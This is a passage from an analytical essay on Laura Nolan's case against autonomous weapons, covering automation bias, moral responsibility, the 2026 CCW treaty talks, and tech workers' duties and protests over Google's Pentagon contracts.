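Requiring a person to approve each attack would not satisfy Nolan either, because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over their own judgement. As an example, she wrote that operators' overconfidence in the Patriot, an American air-defence system, had been cited as a factor in several friendly-fire incidents. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile, and the Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen. The example is awkward for Nolan because she exempted missile defences, which include the Patriot, on the grounds that people fully control them.

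She developed the argument in *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), about a US Army exercise called Project Convergence. The army linked automated target selection to artillery and drones, and boasted that it could detect a target and fire on it within 20 seconds. Nolan doubted that anyone could make a sound decision in that time. She suspected that operators were only pressing an "I-believe button" to approve the computer's choice. She added that operators may get no reward for being careful in a system designed to save seconds.

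Nolan concluded that the law should require meaningful human control over all use of force, whatever the technology. A supporter of autonomous weapons could argue instead that if people only approve what the computer suggests, removing them changes little. The reports of excessive reliance on Maven before the Minab school strike suggest that her concern was justified. But her standard would be difficult to enforce, because an inspector can find out whether an operator approved a strike much more easily than whether the operator understood it.

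Stop Killer Robots makes a similar distinction about Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly recommends people in Gaza as targets. The campaign says Lavender is not an autonomous weapon but raises the same worries about automation bias and the loss of human control.

Nolan also argued that operators can't check an AI's reasons, because it can't give any that a person would understand. In 2019 she wrote that explainable AI, the field that tries to solve this, had made no real progress and might never make any. Her view now looks too pessimistic. Current models can describe their reasoning in ordinary language, and researchers can trace some of the internal steps behind an answer. But the description does not always match what produced the answer, so an operator with 20 seconds still has no reliable way to check.

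### Moral responsibility and the risk of war

One of Nolan's objections would apply even if the weapons worked perfectly. She wrote in her British Pugwash slides that machines are not moral actors and cannot "decide" in any meaningful way. She told The Irish Times that no machine can appreciate what it is to be a person or how grave it is to take a life.

A cruise missile cannot be held responsible either, but people hold those who launch it responsible. Noor reports that supporters of autonomous weapons apply the same principle to them and cite the law of state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for what its forces do even when they exceed their instructions. That makes a government liable, but there may be no individual guilty of a crime if the commander neither intended nor foresaw the attack. Nolan's objection is strongest on this point, because a cruise missile at least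 goes to a target that somebody chose. Her objection will not persuade people who care mainly about the number of deaths, because if machines killed fewer civilians, insisting on human decisions would lead to more deaths.

In her slides, Nolan also asks what could justify killing in war if only one side risks its lives. This question applies just as much to piloted drones, which she would leave legal. Her claim that robots make it easier for states to go to war also partly applies to piloted drones, which she says already do this "to an extent".

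Another of her arguments is more specific to autonomous weapons. She told Benson, in *A.I. experts say killer robots are the next 'weapons of mass destruction'*, that a despot would find it easier to have a few engineers control a fleet of these weapons than to keep troops in line. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. According to Noor, some supporters think machines could also refuse unethical orders, but a despot would have no reason to buy machines that did.

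Nolan also fears a "flash war", which would start by accident when autonomous weapons act faster than people can intervene. She said the likelihood of disaster is proportional to the number of machines in an area. If machines reacting to each other cause the disaster, its likelihood could grow faster than their number, since 10 machines form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. The Slack outages are a precedent, but they don't show how likely such an accident is in war, where a state could let its weapons defend themselves but leave any counter-attack to a person.

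### The case against a treaty

The main argument for autonomous weapons is that they may be more precise than people and so spare civilians. Nolan acknowledged this argument in the summary of her 2022 talk, but replied that highly automated systems have a poor record in complex, high-stakes situations. O'Sullivan called it "faith-based" and said she had never seen evidence that computers are better than people at identifying human qualities. She added that armies would send autonomous drones in swarms of a thousand. If each attack were half as likely to kill civilians but there were ten times as many attacks, five times as many attacks would kill civilians.

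These are good reasons for doubt, but settling the matter would require comparing autonomous and human-controlled weapons in similar battles. Autonomous weapons might well do better against ships or radar stations and worse against insurgents.

Several states also hold that existing humanitarian law is enough. Besides the United States, Noor lists Australia, France, Germany, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom as opponents of a pre-emptive ban. They have a point, because it is already illegal to use a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from fighters. If Nolan is right that the laws of war are "far too complex for machines", those laws already forbid much of what she fears. A treaty could still set clearer limits. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) complained that the prohibitions in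 the UN's draft text mostly repeated existing law, and asked for a specific ban on systems that target people.

It is unclear whether states would obey such a treaty. Nolan told Benson that autonomous weapons offer no strategic advantage, since many countries would soon have them, as happened with drones. This is a good reason for all states to give them up together, but not for one to do so alone. Noor suggests that Pakistan, which supports a ban, might build its own if India continued to develop them.

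Nolan has also said that turning a military drone into an autonomous weapon is "just a software problem". If so, cheating on a treaty would be easy to hide, because inspectors can count drones but can't easily tell what software they will run in a war. She does not expect every state to obey one. She puts some of her hope in moral norms, and points out that the norm against using nuclear weapons is very strong even though several states have them.

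### Reported attacks

The first reported attack by autonomous drones took place in Libya in March 2020. According to Noor, a UN report said that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down members of the Libyan National Army, but it remains unclear whether the drones were operating fully autonomously. In March 2022, analysts identified a Russian KUB-BLA drone in Kyiv, but there was no confirmation that it had chosen its own target.

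By November 2026, campaigners were saying that killer robots had been tested or used in Ukraine and Gaza (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). In KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, activists say that drones that can strike independently have been deployed in a few instances, but not widely. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with ICRAC co-founder Robert Sparrow, describes AI as already killing people, but it covers a broader category that includes AI that directs weapons with "minimal human oversight".

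Nolan was therefore right that such weapons were close, and if the campaigners are correct, armies are now testing them in combat, as she expected. These reports are not enough to judge her prediction that accidents killing civilians were "almost certain", because that would require knowing which attacks a machine had chosen by itself and who the intended targets were.

### Ireland and the Geneva talks

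Ireland's position has moved towards Nolan's. In September 2019 Thomas Pringle, a member of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, asked whether Ireland would join the 29 countries then calling for a ban. The government's reply began with the need for multilateral solutions (Oireachtas, 2019). A few months later Nolan complained that Ireland wanted a political declaration first, and said it would be great to have the country "pushing harder". The foreign ministry told The Irish Times that it also saw value in a legal instrument in the longer term.

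By December 2023 the Irish government held that nobody should develop, deploy or use weapons systems that lack human control (Oireachtas, 2023). By April 2026 Ireland was one of more than 70 countries that wanted to start negotiating a treaty. In June its upper house took up a bill to prohibit autonomous weapons (Oireachtas, 2026). Under the bill, a weapon is autonomous even if a person has set the type of target it looks for, so the ban would cover the Harpy. Nolan and many others had campaigned for such a change, and there is no evidence of how much she contributed to it.

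The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was the campaign's best chance so far. The draft text already combined prohibitions with regulations, as Nolan had wanted. Human Rights Watch called this structure a valuable framework in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In an August paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol (ICRC, 2026). Ireland and six other countries formally proposed negotiations.

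The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Nolan had named Russia as the main obstacle in 2020, and it was again the main one. According to Stanciuc, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates met informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

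Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Austria, Belgium and Brazil had softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

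## Her views on the duties and power of technology workers

Nolan wants governments to agree a treaty, but she also thinks the people who write software have duties. In October 2018 she spoke up alongside workers who were demanding to know what their work was for. In a later profile for Stop Killer Robots, she said technologists have a professional responsibility to speak out about what software does badly. In 2022 she said that a person who can't stop a company can still refuse to contribute to what it does. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, an engineer who is happy to work on missiles has no reason to refuse, but may still want to know where the code will end up, and should still speak up if it doesn't work.

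### Knowing what the work is for

Nolan told The New York Times in 2018 that people can think they are building technology for one purpose and then find out that it is "really twisted". The article gives other examples. Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist, worked on bringing different languages into search. He did not think his research could be part of Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, until he noticed Chinese on his project's list of languages. At Clarifai, an AI start-up that also worked on Maven, eight people worked in a room with paper over the windows, and three sources said that even those eight did not entirely realise what the project was. Clarifai said it had briefed them at the start.

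Nolan returned to the point in her 2022 interview with the Internet Health Report. She said she wanted explicit rules and laws because developers can work on their own part of a project without knowing how the parts fit together. Presumably she meant that people can't object to a project they don't know about.

Google's executives defended confidentiality. Sundar Pichai told staff in August 2018 that the company had always had confidential projects, and that openness could cause problems while teams were still exploring an idea. The day before Poulson quit, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, showed him a draft email saying that Google should not give every employee complete transparency, because it had promised customers confidentiality and wanted its product teams to be free to innovate.

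A promise to a customer is a good reason to keep the customer's data and plans from most employees, but a weaker reason to keep a project's purpose from the people building it. Nolan needed only the project's name to make up her mind about the air-gapped data centres. Secrecy is easier to defend at the exploratory stage, because companies drop many ideas then, but it can mean that staff first hear of a project after the company has committed to it.

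General-purpose AI poses a bigger problem for Nolan's claim. Under its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, Google may not know what the military does with Gemini, so it could not tell its engineers. In that case, a right to be told would help engineers little unless the company first insisted on knowing.

### Speaking about what software cannot do

In the Stop Killer Robots profile, which is undated but probably from the early 2020s, Nolan said that software is good at routine work but very poor at anything ambiguous, and that large technology companies cause harm by overselling it. Her example was Tesla's "Autopilot", which she called a very sophisticated cruise control with the name of a self-driving system.

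She had already described this kind of duty as a professional one in a talk to Irish network engineers in February 2019. According to *INOG::12* (2019), an attendee's account, she said engineering has a code of ethics that puts the public good above the employer's interest when the two conflict. Her example was Uber's Greyball project. According to the attendee, Uber first meant to identify angry taxi drivers who might attack its own drivers, but the project became a way to get around transport regulators.

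Such a code is hard to enforce. Most countries don't require a licence to write software, so programmers can't lose one for breaking the code. Nolan gave another talk on this problem. Its Meetup notice, *Codes of Ethics in Technology*, raises the question of whether companies' principles make a difference without mechanisms for accountability. In 2025 Google deleted its promise on weapons, which suggests that such principles make little difference once a company wants to act against them.

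Her description of software is now dated. Current AI models handle a good deal of ambiguity, especially in language, so an engineer who repeated her words today would mislead people. A duty to speak about the limits of software therefore includes keeping up with how those limits change.

Her most persuasive example is Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. It often wrongly showed money missing from local branches, and the Post Office took legal action against the people who ran them. Courts convicted hundreds of them. Nolan acknowledged "ethical shortcomings" at both organisations, but thought the key to the affair was that Horizon did not let users understand its transactions or correct mistakes. She compared the users' position to a Kafka story, and sees smaller versions of it every day in software that monitors exams, filters job applications or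 stands between people and benefits they may be entitled to.

Horizon supports her concern that even simple software can ruin people who can't see how it reached a result or challenge it. She makes the same complaint about tools that hide their workings from engineers. A better design might not have saved the postmasters, though. Being able to trace a false shortfall would have given them evidence, but many did report errors, and the Post Office kept insisting that Horizon was reliable. Horizon does not support her warning about ambiguity, because bookkeeping is the kind of routine work she says software does well.

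Nolan called autonomous weapons "the canary in the coal mine". She told the Internet Health Report that if people can't agree that automating the highest-stakes decisions is a bad idea, there is little hope for decisions about job applications and welfare.

### Refusing to contribute

Nolan told the Internet Health Report that walking away from something you don't think is right is "a perfectly reasonable thing to do", which makes resignation acceptable but not a duty. She also encouraged developers to question what their companies are doing, though she admitted that this is difficult.

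In the Stop Killer Robots profile she sounds more hopeful, and says individuals can "absolutely" make a difference. Her examples include Max Schrems, who has shaken up international data protection law, and the family of Savita Halappanavar, whose public campaign she credits with helping to change Ireland's abortion law. They used courts and public opinion and didn't have to persuade an employer, so this view is compatible with her less hopeful one.

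In 2018, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, defended working for the US military even when it is unpopular, and warned of what would happen if big technology companies refused to work with the Department of Defense. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that Amazon was then the likely winner of a huge Pentagon cloud contract. Nolan distrusts this argument when executives make it, because company stock makes up much of their pay. But their motives do not make it wrong. Voters elect governments, not Google's engineers, to decide how to defend a country.

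The argument is stronger against workers vetoing a project than against workers refusing to take part in it. Nolan's resignation left the US government free to hire someone else, and she has since tried to change the law, which is how democracies are supposed to settle such questions. The argument is also weaker when applied to someone in Dublin, who has no vote in American elections.

Some people who once objected have changed their position. In 2018, Fei-Fei Li, then a senior AI scientist at Google's cloud business, said that weaponised AI went against her principles. She now says that war has always used the latest tools (Gioino, 2026, *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*). She is probably right about war, but that does not give any particular engineer a reason to build the tools.

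Another objection, from people who share Nolan's aims, is that someone who resigns can no longer argue in meetings, warn colleagues or vote in a union. Emma Jackson (2025), who has worked at Google for over 20 years and organises with the Alphabet Workers Union, urged her colleagues to join together to resist the militarisation of their work. Nolan argued with senior people at Google and still thought it necessary to leave, and her interview about Maven took her to the United Nations. But if every objector had left in early 2018, nobody would have been left to sign the letter against Maven.

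### TechWontBuildIt Dublin

In 2018 Nolan went beyond individual refusal and founded TechWontBuildIt Dublin, a group for technology workers worried about the ethics of their industry. American workers were using the same name as a slogan. KQED's *In a Direct Challenge to Their Employers, Tech Workers Begin to Organize* describes a meeting in San Francisco under that slogan, where more than 100 people discussed how to stop their companies from creating products they considered unethical.

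The Dublin group, which seems to have become Tech Won't Build It Ireland by mid-2019, mainly held discussions. TOG, a Dublin workshop, hosted one in July, and its notice, *Tech discussion* (2019), suggests topics such as mass surveillance, tracking devices in the city's parks and the working conditions of social media moderators. Journalists could come to every second meeting, but nobody was allowed to repeat what was said. In October a privacy expert from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties answered the group's questions about fighting surveillance technology, including a Belfast company's sale of facial recognition to Israel, according to ICCL's *The human cost of surveillance tech* (2019).

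Such meetings could help with the isolation Nolan had felt over Maven, which she could not really discuss with anyone outside Google. There is no sign that the group stopped a product, and a discussion group has no means to do so. Nolan seems to have understood this, because at the February 2019 talk she also advised engineers to consider joining a union. She said one union, Unite, had offered to open a technology branch if 50 people joined.

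### Google's Pentagon agreement of 2026

The April 2026 agreement tested how much power Google's workers still had. Under its terms, Google's technology is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful uses.

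Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the letter asked Google to reject all classified work, and some 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly. By early May it had around a thousand signatures. Google kept the agreement and told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

That month Nolan told Fortune why workers had less influence than in 2018. She said layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened them, and companies wanted to spend the money on AI, which they thought might even replace engineers. Technology workers had never organised particularly well, because employers had usually treated them well. After Maven, Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

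The numbers are consistent with a decline. A thousand signatures is about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 people Google's parent company now employs, while about 5% of full-time staff signed the Maven letter.

Layoffs probably explain less of this than Nolan suggested. Tech Policy Press' *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts* reports that over a thousand employees signed a petition against work for US border enforcement in 2019, and over a thousand signed a letter against police contracts in 2020. Google was growing in both years. A thousand signatures is fairly normal for a protest against a government contract at Google, and the Maven letter was the exception.

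Insecurity can also push workers to organise. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, interviewed 44 American organisers and found that growing precarity had spurred efforts to form unions. They spoke only to people already organising, so their study can't show how common this response is. But it fits what happened in Britain. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that DeepMind staff had voted to unionise over such contracts. A union could address the weak organisation that Laura Nolan described, although the vote did not oblige Google to drop any of the contracts.

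Her point about closed forums is better supported, though she had left Google and must have learned of most of the closures from others. In 2018 an internal blog post drew attention to Maven. In 2026 a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the deal and some had not heard of the letter.

Her explanation does not consider what a company can lose by refusing. Maven was a small contract, and Google was not punished for giving it up. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms. Even if Google's workers had been better organised, its management would have had much more to lose than in 2018. Pressure had some effect at OpenAI, where staff protested and customers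 boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

Several people left Google, including Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind. He had first tried to stop sales of cloud services to US immigration enforcement, then spent about two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he had lunch with Jeff Dean and wrote a set of limits for government contracts, which Google never evaluated. His efforts failed even though he had better access than most employees ever get. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also resigned and wrote to colleagues that management had "lost its moral compass", according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*.

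Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people. Her job was to make electricity grids more efficient, so her work was less directly connected to weapons than Nolan's had been. Her decision rests on the broader principle that working for an organisation contributes to what it does.

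Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. Google says the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. But according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, the contract bars both companies from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli government, so a protest that persuaded Google's managers might come too late. Liguori's resignation did not end either contract, but Breese reports that it helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff, which makes it easier for employees who resign later to explain why.
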